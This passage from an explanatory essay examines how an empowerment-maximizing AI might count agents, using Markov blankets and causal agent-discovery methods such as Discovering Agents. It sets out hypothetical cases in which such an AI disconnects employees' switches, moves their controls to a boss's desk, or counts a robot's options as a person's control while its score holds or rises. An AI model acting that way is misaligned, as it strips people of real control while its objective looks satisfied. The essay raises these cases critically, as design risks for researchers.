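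To fit the model, the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the large-scale variables and estimating those variables from the labels, and then updates the rules that govern both. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each test system and kept the run with the best score. The score improves when the model makes the data more probable and worsens when the model is unnecessarily complex.

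The first test was a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball striking one end sends the ball at the far end swinging out. An older method, which assumes that the boundary always consists of the same elements, found one object centred on the middle ball however the balls moved. The new algorithm found two solutions. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object, whichever side they are on, the still balls are the environment, and the boundary exists only during collisions. In the other, the still balls are the boundary, the moving ball on one side is the object and the moving ball on the other side is the environment. Beck and Ramstead note that people tend to see the cradle in the same two ways, as a single pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. The motion of the balls is compatible with both. An AI faces a similar choice when it has to decide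 whether to treat a team or its members as the agent.

A second test used a burning fuse, and the best solutions labelled the flame as the object. This answers a common criticism that blankets can't describe flames, whose matter is constantly replaced. Some lower-scoring runs instead labelled the burned stretch behind the flame.

The other two tests give less support for using the algorithm to count agents. One used the Lorenz attractor, in which a point moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labelled the point as the object near one loop and as the environment near the other. It treats the inside and the outside symmetrically, so the fit doesn't determine which side is the agent. The last test used a simulated cell that formed from a disordered mixture of particles. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, the membrane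 before and after it grew rotating threads, and the nucleus before and after it tightened. An AI that scored each of these objects separately would treat a change in the membrane's shape as the end of one agent and the start of another.

The algorithm is also unsuitable for computing empowerment as it stands. Beck and Ramstead warn that it can divide up a system sensibly but makes unreliable predictions, because it assumes linear dynamics and treats any departure from them as noise. Without new data, its labels soon drift towards equal probabilities. Computing empowerment requires predicting what would follow from each possible action, so the algorithm could at best supply the boundary, and another model would have to supply the channel.

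A simpler method shows more directly how people could be merged. A program discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest into clusters that share a lot of information. It then tests whether the inside of each cluster is nearly independent of the outside, given the cluster's boundary variables. If the test fails, the program regroups the variables into fewer clusters and tests again. Once the test passes, it sorts each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal ones.

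In a simulated world of small controllers, such a program quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also needed many samples and tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. It classified a set of separate solar panels as a single agent because they all responded to sunlight in the same way, so their variables carried the same information. The group also passed the blanket test. The test can't separate the panels, because several things that each have a blanket also have one when taken together.

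The mistake is harmless for solar panels. But suppose the four employees from the earlier example, each with a switch for a separate light, have always flicked their switches at the same moment, though they could have acted differently from one another at any time. A program of this kind could treat the four switches as one actuator with two positions, which has 1 bit of empowerment. An AI could then disconnect three of the switches without lowering the score, because the remaining light can still be on or off. If it counted the employees separately, disconnecting those switches would lower the sum of their scores from 4 bits to 1.

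### Directed boundaries that can leak

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposes a definition of boundaries that avoids some of these problems. He wants a concept that an AI could use to recognize and respect living systems, from cells to humanity as a whole. He divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts: the viscera, which are the inside of the system; the active boundary, made up of the features that the viscera mainly control; the passive boundary, made up of those that the environment mainly controls; and the environment, which is everything else. He calls the result an approximate directed Markov blanket, "directed" because the active boundary carries influence outwards and the passive boundary carries it inwards.

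Critch uses two quantities, both measured in bits, to show how far a real system falls short of a perfect blanket. If both are zero, the blanket is perfect. Infiltration is the information that gets from the environment into the viscera and active boundary without passing through the passive boundary. Exfiltration is the information that gets from the viscera into the environment and passive boundary without passing through the active boundary.

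This version of the test solves the problem of Ben's switch, which no longer has to be part of Ana's boundary, because the test measures only how much information one moment gives about the next. Ana's intention is the viscera, her switch is the active boundary, the lamp she sees is the passive boundary, and Ben and his switch are the environment. Her next move depends on her present intention and on the lamp, so Ben's switch adds no further information and infiltration is 0. The lamp's next state depends on the two switches, so her intention adds nothing once their positions are known, and exfiltration is 0 too.

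The two quantities depend on how one combines the leaks at different times. Suppose that every tenth night a supplier rewrites a shop's price list without any message to the staff, choosing at random between two lists. Each time, 1 bit enters the shop without crossing its passive boundary. The average infiltration is 0.1 bits per night, but the maximum is 1 bit. Critch's definition allows either measure, and an AI that tolerated up to half a bit would recognize the shop's boundary if it used the average but reject it if it used the maximum.

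Critch also requires the boundary and viscera together to implement a decision-making process that keeps the system going, including its boundary. This rules out many arbitrary sets of variables, since a random handful of objects in a kitchen doesn't act to preserve itself. A decision rule, as he defines it, predicts the system's next internal state and action using only its present viscera and boundary. If such a rule describes the system perfectly, there can be no infiltration.

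Critch's definition of a boundary doesn't rule out groups, and he doesn't intend it to. His examples include a cell membrane, the fence around a yard and a national border. He argues that crossing a boundary isn't necessarily a violation. When two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA, each follows its own decision rule and neither violates the other's boundary. An AI that only kept leakage across boundaries low would miss the difference between crossing and violating, and might try to stop people from sharing a bank account or moving in together.

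Critch draws a comparison with functional decision theory, under which an agent deciding what to do should treat every system that runs its decision procedure as itself. Under that theory, counting identical solar panels as one agent is not obviously wrong. Critch notes that this only moves the problem, because one still has to draw boundaries between algorithms and decide when two of them are the same.

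### Many blankets in one world

The main difficulty for an AI that counts agents by their Markov blankets is that there are too many blankets. In a Bayesian network, the parents, children and co-parents of any set of variables form a blanket around it, although sometimes nothing is left outside. A network of 20 variables has more than a million such sets. Beck and Ramstead point out that the number grows combinatorially with the size of the system, and grows further when boundaries can move. They conclude that a blanket shows only that a system can be divided in a certain way.

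Friston's theory allows for many blankets. He describes a solar system whose bodies interact through their surfaces, then a planet with its weather, a city with its commuters, a commuter's brain, and the brain's cells, each with a blanket that hides smaller blankets inside it. In his theory, there is "no privileged scale", except the scale that matters for the thing in question. *Multiscale integration* likewise gives blankets to both a cell and a whole human being. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes the boundaries as "relative and variable", and gives any organism an almost endless series of blankets within blankets. *Answering Schrödinger's question* adds that a blanket could consist of carefully chosen web pages around a particular province.

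Blankets may also be almost universal. *On Bayesian mechanics* reports that, for a very broad class of random systems, the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the system grows. This result was meant to defend the theory against critics who doubted that blankets are common enough. But if nearly everything has a blanket, an AI looking for agents can't use blankets to distinguish a person from a weather system or a department.

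Cells, people and organizations may all be agents in their own way, so a theory of agents arguably need not produce a single boundary. That is reasonable in biology, where researchers can study each level separately. But an empowerment maximizer has to choose one action, and different levels can favour different actions, as in the examples of the switches and the dial.

To choose among the many possible partitions, Beck and Ramstead use Occam's razor. Their algorithm favors the partition that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They compare the resulting labels to "proton", which is useful because it lets a physicist predict how a particle will behave without considering what goes on inside it. They claim that good labels help with prediction and compression, but don't claim any deeper significance for them.

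This criterion is sensible for choosing a model but doubtful for deciding whom to help, because it does not depend on whether each person has control over anything. A simple description may well treat a disciplined team as one object and a quarrelsome team as several. If the AI followed it, people who cooperated closely could lose their separate scores because they were easy to predict together.

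### A modelling device or a real border

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that much of the literature confuses what they call Pearl blankets with what they call Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is part of a statistical model. It identifies which variables matter for estimating another, and it need not correspond to a physical boundary. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real border in the world, like a cell membrane. They accept that Pearl blankets are useful, but deny that the mathematics that justifies them also justifies Friston blankets.

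Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles in a "primordial soup" clump together and a blanket appears to form around some of them. They list the choices Friston made before calculating the blanket. He counted only electrochemical influences between particles, although the simulation also included Newtonian forces. He took the eight most densely connected nodes as the internal states, and a different cut-off would have made the inside larger or smaller. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would also have changed the graph.

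A Markov blanket exists relative to a set of variables and dependencies, which researchers choose according to their data and purposes. A finer model of the knee-jerk reflex would place the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, a still finer one would add the chemicals at the nearest synapse, and each change would move the blanket. Statistical model selection doesn't remove this dependence, because the best model depends on the data researchers decide to collect. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that if someone already has a good reason to prefer one model, that reason settles the boundary and the blanket adds little.

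Defenders of the theory might restrict the claim to blankets around systems that minimize free energy, which roughly measures how surprising a system's observations are. Bruineberg and colleagues respond that this excludes too little. Researchers have also described the Earth's climate, enzyme reactions and the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates engine speed, as minimizing free energy.

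*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with many commentaries. In one of them, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but see the two kinds of blanket as ends of a continuum. A researcher can start with a blanket as a convenient device and then add details about the actual boundary, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane. Each addition makes the model more specific about real mechanisms. They also argue that the blanket remains useful in such a model because it specifies which parts concern the boundary.

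This seems right for cells, where biochemistry provides independent evidence that the membrane matters. It is less clear what would provide such evidence for the boundary between an employee and a firm. A modeler could add payroll records, contracts or the chain of command, and each might justify a different boundary. The added details would then determine what counts as a unit, which is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues claim.

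*There is no "inference within a model"* makes the opposite criticism, that the article is too generous. It argues that using blankets to mark an agent's boundary can't work if they are treated only as a device. It also argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the body. An AI faces a practical form of that question when it has to decide whether a person's phone counts as one of their sensors. That decision changed the score in the corridor with four doors.

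Beck and Ramstead wrote partly in response to such criticisms, and they answer some of them by showing that moving and short-lived boundaries can be modelled, which critics had doubted. But they concede that choosing a blanket requires one to "step outside" the free energy principle and bring in a further principle. Critics and defenders therefore agree that a blanket alone isn't enough to identify an agent, which is the point that matters most for counting agents.

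### An agent that moves

Another objection is that a blanket with a fixed set of variables can't follow an agent that moves in response to its surroundings. Suppose a world model divides a corridor into cells and has one variable for the contents of each cell at each moment. Ana starts in the middle cell and walks left if a signal is red and right if it is green. At the first moment, a blanket can enclose the middle cell. At the second, a blanket around only the left cell misses Ana if the signal is green. A blanket around both the left and right cells always encloses her, but it also encloses whatever is in the cell she didn't enter.

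Waiting to see which way she goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model's probabilities before anyone observes what happens. If the AI already knew the value of every variable, learning one couldn't change its estimate of another, so every set of variables would pass the test. The problem doesn't arise for a rock or a train on a fixed timetable, but it typically does for agents, because they adjust their movements to what they observe.

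You can avoid the problem by building a model with a variable for "Ana's state, wherever she is". But you have to identify Ana before you can build that model, so you no longer need a blanket to find her. If this were the only solution, Markov blankets would be useless for discovering agents, even if they described known agents well.

That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the blanket must consist of variables in the original graph. We can define new variables as functions of the whole state of the world, such as the temperature of Ana's skin and the light that falls on it. These variables track her skin as she moves. We can know that they form a blanket without knowing where her skin is, so there is no circularity. Critch defines the boundary as a function of the complete world state, and Beck and Ramstead's changing labels do something similar with data.

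A narrower objection remains. The graph's arrows distinguish causes from effects, and the empowerment formula relies on that distinction to separate actuators from sensors. Variables defined freely on top of the graph don't automatically preserve it. One possible remedy is to require that every intervention on the new variables correspond to some intervention on the original ones, so that "Ana raises her arm" matches a definite change in the contents of the cells. An AI would have to search a vast number of possible functions for variables that meet this condition, in addition to the many possible sets of variables.

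### Blankets as a matter of degree

Few real boundaries are perfect, so recent attempts to detect agents accept a blanket if the information that the inside and outside still share, given the blanket, is below some tolerance. Dropping the requirement of exact independence removes the objection that strict blankets hardly exist in nature. An agent with a perfectly sealed interior could not exchange anything with its surroundings, and an observer knows even its senses and actions only imperfectly.

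The number of agents also depends on the tolerance and on what the AI records, even when the people themselves don't change. Suppose Ana and Ben run a shop, and each forms a belief about whether the till is full. The till is full half the time, and each of them is right nine times out of ten. If the AI records only their beliefs, the beliefs share about 0.32 bits, by the same arithmetic as for the bulb. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the AI can't separate Ana and Ben and counts them as one agent. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, it counts two. If it also records the state of the till, the leftover information is 0, so it counts two under any tolerance.

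Choosing the boundary with the smallest leak would favour large units, because when two people who influence each other are treated as one unit, their mutual influence no longer counts as a leak. A unit that includes the entire modelled world has no leak at all, since nothing is outside it. A rule that prefers small units would counteract this, but the designers would have to decide how strong to make it. They could instead set the tolerance at the value that gives the best predictions, but, as with Occam's razor, the boundaries that predict best may not be the ones that matter to the people involved.

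A graded measure is useful because it can show how a boundary changes over time. An AI could use it to notice that a supplier's overnight changes were making a shop less independent, or that the AI's own messages were influencing people's decisions by a route they couldn't see. To do this, the AI only has to choose a boundary once and track how much it leaks, but the measure doesn't determine which boundary to choose.

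### Person or group

Even perfect blankets can leave open where an agent ends, as the example of the four employees and their dial shows. The number an employee types is the active state, and the employee's view of the dial is the sensory state. Given these, the employee's mind is independent of the other three employees, provided the model also includes anything they tell one another. The firm has a blanket too, made up of the four numbers and the four views of the dial. Every pair and every group of three also has one.

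That makes fifteen possible units, and there are also fifteen ways to divide the four employees into separate units. For ten employees, there are 115,975 ways. All the blankets are exact, so comparing how much they leak can't show which units to use. The AI installs the dial if it counts the firm's control, and the switches if it counts each individual's control and treats their colleagues as random, but the blanket test doesn't determine whose control it should count.

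The definition also allows two boundaries for the shop whose shutters run on the landlord's timer. If the AI starts from the minds of the staff, the timer lies outside the blanket and the staff only observe the shutters. If it starts from everything on the premises, the timer is an internal state, the shutters are an active state, and the landlord's setting is a sensory state. Both divisions satisfy the definition, but only the first gives the shop the correct score. To find this out, the AI would have to change what the staff want and see whether the shutters respond.

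## Can causal experiments show which decisions belong to which agent?

An experiment can distinguish a person who controls something from a thing that moves on a schedule, even when a record of past behaviour can't. If closing a shop's shutters late starts to have different consequences, a person who sets the closing time will change it, while a timer that nobody adjusts will carry on as before. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm fits this definition because it will change its prices when it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, since it won't change if the pipe gets wider.

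An earlier test, in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), uses only observed behaviour. It describes a system either as a device, by listing the output for each input, or as an agent, by naming a function that the system optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from what the system does. If the system is an agent, stating its goal should describe its behaviour more briefly than listing its responses. Kenton and colleagues see two problems. A system with a single yes-or-no choice already has such a short description that no goal can shorten it, and the test may count the rock as an agent, because an optimiser in its place would also block the pipe. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that behaviour may not distinguish agents from other things even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret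 one system as an agent.

The compression test has the advantage that it gives a probability instead of a yes or no and works on a recording, without interfering with the system. But someone must first specify which variables are the system's inputs and outputs, so the test takes the boundary as given. The causal method starts from a list of variables and works out which ones are decisions, what they are for, and which belong to the same agent.

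### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides whether to go left or right (the variable D). Because the floor is icy, its new position, X, is on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The variable U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing right is better, because the mouse then gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left.

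An ordinary causal graph of this situation has an arrow from D to X and another from X to U, but it doesn't show that the mouse goes right because of the cheese. A ball that rolls right on a tilted floor would have the same graph. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable, which they call object-level, a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is the likely location of the cheese, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. The result is a mechanised causal graph.

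In this graph, arrows can also run from one mechanism to another, and these arrows are the evidence of agency. If someone puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and the mouse learns this, it changes its rule, because heading left now succeeds 70% of the time. It also changes its rule if the ice gets so bad that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose three times out of four. The graph therefore has arrows to the decision rule from the mechanisms of the ice and the cheese. The ball would roll right in every case, so its graph would have neither arrow.

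The mouse can adapt to a change only if it knows about it. Suppose it plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. Moving the cheese in a single round is an object-level intervention, and the mouse has no chance to react. Changing the odds in every round is a mechanism intervention. The mouse adjusts, and the experimenter can infer its new rule from its behavior once that settles. With people, Kenton and colleagues note, it is quicker to tell them about the change.

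Algorithm 1 builds the mechanised graph from the results of such interventions. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, it holds all the other variables fixed, sets the first to different values and checks whether the second changes. Holding the rest fixed rules out indirect routes, so any change must be a direct effect. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of variables and, if necessary, for every setting of the others. The mouse example has six variables, including the mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs. With 20 variables of two values each, there are 380 pairs and up to 262,144 settings of the other variables for each pair, or nearly 100 million combinations. Faster procedures exist, but they usually need further assumptions about the system.

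### What a decision is for

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, though it presumably cares only about the cheese. Algorithm 1 tells the two apart with two more checks on each arrow between mechanisms. For an arrow from W's mechanism to V's, it first stops W from affecting anything else and checks whether V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism. If it does, V adapts to W for W's own sake rather than for what W leads to. The algorithm then stops V from affecting anything and checks that the response disappears. If the response continues, V changes for some reason other than its effects, as a rock might shrink in the cold whether or not it is blocking a pipe. An arrow that passes both checks is a terminal edge.

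The arrow from the cheese passes both checks. The first check has nothing to cut, because U affects nothing else in the model. In the second, the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, so the mouse has no reason to care where the cheese is. The arrow from the ice fails the first check. The mouse cares about its position only as a means to getting cheese, so it ignores the ice if its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up.

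Algorithm 2 turns the terminal edges into a diagram of agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a utility, something an agent wants for its own sake, if a terminal edge starts from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through a chain, get the same colour, and each colour stands for one agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the rule to a robot that acts twice while a human can override its actions. Both the robot's decisions respond to the same utility, so the algorithm correctly assigns them to a single agent.

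This method can correct the mistake about the shop's shutters. Suppose the world model includes the shop's takings, which the staff care about, and the landlord's insurance bill, and closing time affects both. If late closing starts to attract customers, the staff may change their prices, but the timer stays as it is. If the insurer starts to charge more for late closing, the landlord resets the timer. Algorithm 2 gives the timer the same colour as the insurance bill, and the prices the same colour as the takings. An AI would then not count the staff as controlling the shutters, so it would have a reason to install the manual switch.

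The algorithms identify the actions in the empowerment formula, but not which later observation to measure. The mouse's empowerment is about 0.19 bits if that observation is its new position, because the ice garbles a quarter of its choices, and about 0.12 bits if the observation is whether it got the cheese. The utility would be a natural choice of observation, but using it would limit the score to control over what the agent is known to want, and empowerment was attractive partly because the assistant didn't need to know this.

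### Who drops out of the count

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram if five assumptions hold:

- Each agent plays its best response to the others in every situation, including after any change the experimenter makes to the mechanisms.
- An agent with several equally good decision rules chooses among them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
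- Terminal edges point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.
- If each decision is linked to the utilities of its agent that it can affect, the links form separate clusters, with exactly one agent in each.

The method doesn't require people to respond in the best way. It finds a decision if the model includes the decision's goal, or a step towards it, and if the agent cares enough to change its behaviour when it learns of a change. Under these weaker conditions, the algorithm may also label some things as decisions when they aren't. It can still miss a person who sticks to a habit after its consequences have changed, because that person, like the rock, doesn't respond to the change. Empowerment seemed safer than guessing people's goals partly because people behave erratically, and a causal search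 for agents brings back part of that problem.

Kenton and colleagues expect automatic discovery to suit cases where experiments are easy to run, such as software simulations. But to test real people, an AI would have to change what their actions lead to, which would interfere with the control it is supposed to increase. It could instead run the experiments inside its world model, but it would find only the adaptations that the model already predicts.

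The assumption about clusters matters most for counting agents, and Kenton and colleagues call the others "more benign". Because no experiment could show whether two unrelated decisions come from one agent or two, they assume two. A person who grows vegetables and keeps a choir's accounts could therefore count as two agents if neither activity affects the other. A sum of scores would hardly change, but an aggregate that gives each agent equal weight would count this person twice.

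A more serious case is a person who can't directly affect what they care about. Kenton and colleagues give an abstract example, which can be illustrated with two heated rooms. Ana's switch warms only Ben's room, Ben's switch warms both rooms, neither can see what the other does, and each cares only about their own comfort. Ana's habits affect her comfort indirectly, because Ben sets his switch based on how warm she usually makes his room. But her action has no direct path to her own comfort, so Algorithm 2 labels both her decision and her comfort as ordinary chance variables. It therefore identifies Ben as an agent and treats Ana as part of his environment.

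An empowerment maximizer that used this output would never compute a score for Ana, though she is the one with less control over her own life. The same could happen in the firm with four light switches. Suppose each employee cares about their own light, the boss cares about the overall pattern, and the AI moves all the switches to the boss's desk. The other three employees can no longer affect anything they care about. Unless the experiments include reconnecting their switches, the algorithm now finds one agent with 4 bits where it used to find four agents with 1 bit each. The average score per agent has risen from 1 bit to 4, and a penalty for inequality has no effect because the algorithm finds only one agent. An AI could avoid this by fixing its list of agents before it acts, but then it would stop discovering agents.

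### People and machines that share a goal

Kenton and colleagues report that their colouring rule fails when two agents share a utility. Their example is the assistance game, a standard model of a robot that tries to achieve what a human wants without knowing what that is. The human knows their own preference and makes two decisions. The robot also makes two decisions, and can see the human's decisions but not the preference. All four decisions affect a single utility, which counts equally for both agents. Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 draws the right mechanised graph here. Algorithm 2 then gives all four decisions the same colour because they respond to the same utility, so it identifies the human and the robot as a single agent.

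Kenton and colleagues don't discuss empowerment, but we can work out what would happen if an empowerment maximizer took its list of agents from Algorithm 2. Suppose a person has a switch for one light, a household robot has switches for three others, and both respond only to whether the house is lit as the person likes. The person alone has 1 bit of empowerment. If the two are merged into one agent, that agent has 4 bits, because the formula counts all four switches as its actions. If the robot takes over the person's switch, the merged agent still has 4 bits, although the person now has none. If the robot gets a fifth switch and a fifth light, the score rises to 5 bits, although the person can do nothing new. An AI that maximized this score would be increasing machines' options and counting them as human control.

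The failure affects the empowerment maximizer's own actions only if they respond to the person's goal. An AI that cares solely about the person's channel capacity has a different utility from the person, so the colouring rule might treat them as separate agents. Designers could also rule that the AI's own actions never count as the person's. That would protect the person from this one machine, but it wouldn't cover other assistants in the house that pursue the person's goals, or programs the AI launches to do part of its work. Designers would have to name each of these, or find a general rule for telling a person from a helper.

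The same rule also merges people. If the four employees with the dial all respond to the same utility, such as whether the day's orders go out, Algorithm 2 treats them as one agent, and the AI installs the dial, as it does when it counts the firm. Two parents who both care most about their child's health would be one agent in every decision that serves it, so an AI could move all of those decisions to one parent without lowering the score.

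Merging people with identical goals seems harmless as long as the world model is correct about the goals and the goals never change, since each person would do what the others want anyway. But two people can agree on an aim and disagree about how to reach it, and parents who agree today may not agree next year. The employee who loses a switch can no longer use it to act on a later change of mind. Empowerment is supposed to protect people's ability to pursue whatever they turn out to want, and a boundary that depends on what they want now weakens that protection.

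Kenton and colleagues suggest a condition involving sufficient recall as a possible fix. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between the mechanisms of its own decisions never form a loop. A person who makes two decisions in turn, and remembers the first when making the second, normally has sufficient recall. The best first decision depends on how they will act later, but once they know what they did first, the best second decision doesn't depend on the rule that produced the first. An algorithm could therefore avoid merging decisions whose mechanisms form a loop.

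In a simple example, a person wants either tea or coffee and presses one of two buttons, and a robot that sees only the button brings a drink. The person's best choice of button depends on how the robot interprets the buttons, and the robot's best interpretation depends on which button the person presses for each drink. These dependencies form a loop, so the algorithm would correctly treat the person and the robot as two agents.

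But if the robot can also see which drink the person wants, it should bring that drink whatever rule the person follows in pressing buttons, and the loop disappears. The condition would then no longer separate them, so an assistant that knew its user well enough would again count as part of the user. The condition could also split one person in two. Suppose a pianist's hands move at the same moment and the model treats them as separate decisions, neither of which can observe the other. The best rule for each hand then depends on the rule for the other, which forms a loop. A modeller could fix this by recording both hands as one action, but would already have to know that they belong to one pianist.

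These cases follow from the definition of sufficient recall, and Kenton and colleagues leave the details of the repair to future work. Later attempts at the repair are hard to find. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds on the same kind of graph, but it is mainly about when several agents can usefully count as one, not how to separate agents with a common goal.

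### Thermostats, reflexes and trained machines

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the experiment takes its design process into account. Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so it doesn't adapt and isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

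They say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error. The learned policy is frozen once training ends, so it won't adapt if the consequences of its actions change, but retraining would produce a different policy. The training process is therefore part of the agent. A language model that changes its plan when told that the consequences have changed would seem to pass the test without retraining, so the result isn't the same for all AI systems.

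In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. The author hoped for a notion of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves and don't only inherit their agency from whatever made them. Humans would qualify, since they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

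The time a causal experiment allows for adaptation affects who counts as an agent. Suppose a warehouse worker follows a written procedure for loading lorries, and the lorries change so that the procedure now wastes space. If the worker keeps to the procedure, a one-day test finds no decision in the loading. If the manager rewrites the procedure after a month, a test that lasts that long finds a decision that belongs to the manager. If the worker is allowed to suggest changes, and the manager usually accepts them, the loading also responds to what the worker cares about. An empowerment maximizer would have a different list of agents for the same warehouse in each of these three cases.

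### The variables someone chose to include

The algorithms need a list of variables that identifies which ones are mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott also co-wrote, doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. If we draw the mouse example with mechanism variables, the algorithm finds an agent. If we draw it as an ordinary causal model without them, the algorithm finds none, although the two are essentially the same model.

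The paper gives a partial answer for situations that repeat. Suppose a program pulls one of several levers, receives a reward, and then pulls again using a rule that depends on the first round. If the graph omits the first round, each lever's reward odds appear to influence the later rule directly, and merging the rounds gives a mechanised graph. The mechanisms are then whatever stays fixed within a round and changes only between rounds. Roman Leventov, a commenter in the online discussion, objected that people can change their policy after a single event, so for them there is no stable line between a round and the rule that governs it. This objection seems stronger for people than for mice or simple programs, since one piece of news can change how someone behaves from then on.

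MacDermott and colleagues avoid mechanism variables by measuring how much better a goal predicts behaviour than the assumption that the system acts at random. In their version of the example, the mouse can see the cheese. It scores about 0.28 bits if it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 1 bit if it always does. The method gives degrees of goal-directedness, where Algorithm 2 gives only a yes or no. They ran it in small simulated worlds. They warn that the score also depends heavily on the chosen variables, and may be misleadingly low if a system pursues something nobody thought to measure. The method scores a given set of decisions, so it doesn't show whether they all belong to one person.

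Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables, which they describe as a frame for modelling the system. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. A model with all three variables labels the blueprint as the decision and the correctness of the reading as the utility. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer is labelled the decision. If the modeller leaves out only the correctness of the reading, the thermometer is labelled the utility. Each label makes sense for its own model. In general, when a decision is missing from the model, the algorithm moves the label to what the decision affects, and when a utility is missing, it moves the label to what the utility depends on.

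Leaving variables out of a model can also merge agents. Suppose the landlord's rent is a share of the shop's takings, and the staff's pay is another share. If the model includes rent and pay, the timer responds to rent for its own sake and the prices respond to pay, so the landlord and the staff are separate agents. If the model includes only the takings, the same experiments make both the timer and the prices appear to respond to the takings for their own sake. Algorithm 2 then gives them the same colour, and the model again counts the shop as controlling shutters that its staff can't control.

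The level of detail has the same effect in actor-critic systems, a common design for machines that learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, which changes the state of the world and leads to a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction, and the critic's goal is to match its predictions to the actual rewards. Algorithm 2 finds two agents with different utilities, and neither utility is the reward itself.

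If the model leaves out the critic and its predictions, the algorithm finds one agent that acts to increase the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this less detailed model accurate too, and it shows more directly that the system is trying to influence the world. It would be a mistake to model the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary mechanism. A standard analysis of that third model suggests that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although in practice it tries to influence both.

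If an AI adds up agents' scores, the total depends on how many agents it identifies. Suppose a manager rates four products by expected profit and a salesperson always offers customers the one with the highest rating. If the AI models both, the salesperson has 2 bits because there are four products to choose from, and the manager also has 2 bits because the ratings determine which product the salesperson offers. The total is 4 bits. If the AI leaves out the ratings, it finds one agent with 2 bits. It would then count no loss if someone replaced the manager's ratings with a fixed list, as long as the salesperson could still offer any of the four products.

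In a reply to readers, Kenton expected that simplifying a model would preserve whether it contains any agency, but not the exact number of agents. He had no results on this at the time. Kenton and colleagues had also suggested, without giving an argument, that the one-agent model of the actor-critic case is a faithful simplification of the two-agent model. Jørgensen and colleagues have since proved this. Both models correctly predict the effects of intervening on the variables they share, so experiments on those variables cannot settle whether an AI should count one agent or two.

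## When does a group count as one agent in a causal model?

The proof that an actor and a critic can count as one agent is part of a wider account of groups. Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as a collective agent if describing its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal correctly predicts them. People do this informally when they say that a country wants a treaty or that a company has a new strategy. The group doesn't need a leader or a goal that all its members share, so a jazz ensemble or a market of buyers and sellers could qualify.

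Their main worry is that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals and abilities that none of them has alone. Their condition for treating a group as one agent combines two older ideas, causal games and causal abstraction. They don't discuss empowerment, but an AI choosing whether to score a firm or its employees could borrow this condition and count the firm as a unit if it behaves like one agent.

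### Causal games

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) add agents' decisions and utilities to an ordinary causal graph and call the result a causal game. In their example, a worker is hard-working with probability p and otherwise lazy. The worker chooses whether to go to university, and a firm's automated system, which sees only the worker's education, then decides whether to offer a job. A job gives the worker 5 units of utility, while going to university lowers utility by 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

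If education reveals nothing about the worker, hiring is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) to the firm and rejecting is worth −p, so hiring is better when p is above 1/3. The mechanised version of the game therefore has an arrow from p to the firm's decision rule, like the arrow from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. It also has arrows between the two agents' decision rules, because the worker's best choice depends on whom the firm hires and the firm's best rule depends on who goes to university.

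When rules depend on each other like this, a game can have several solutions. If p is above 1/3, there is one Nash equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone, and another in which everybody goes and the firm hires only graduates. A model with a single decision-maker normally has one solution, and several of the cases below depend on this difference.

### Causal abstraction

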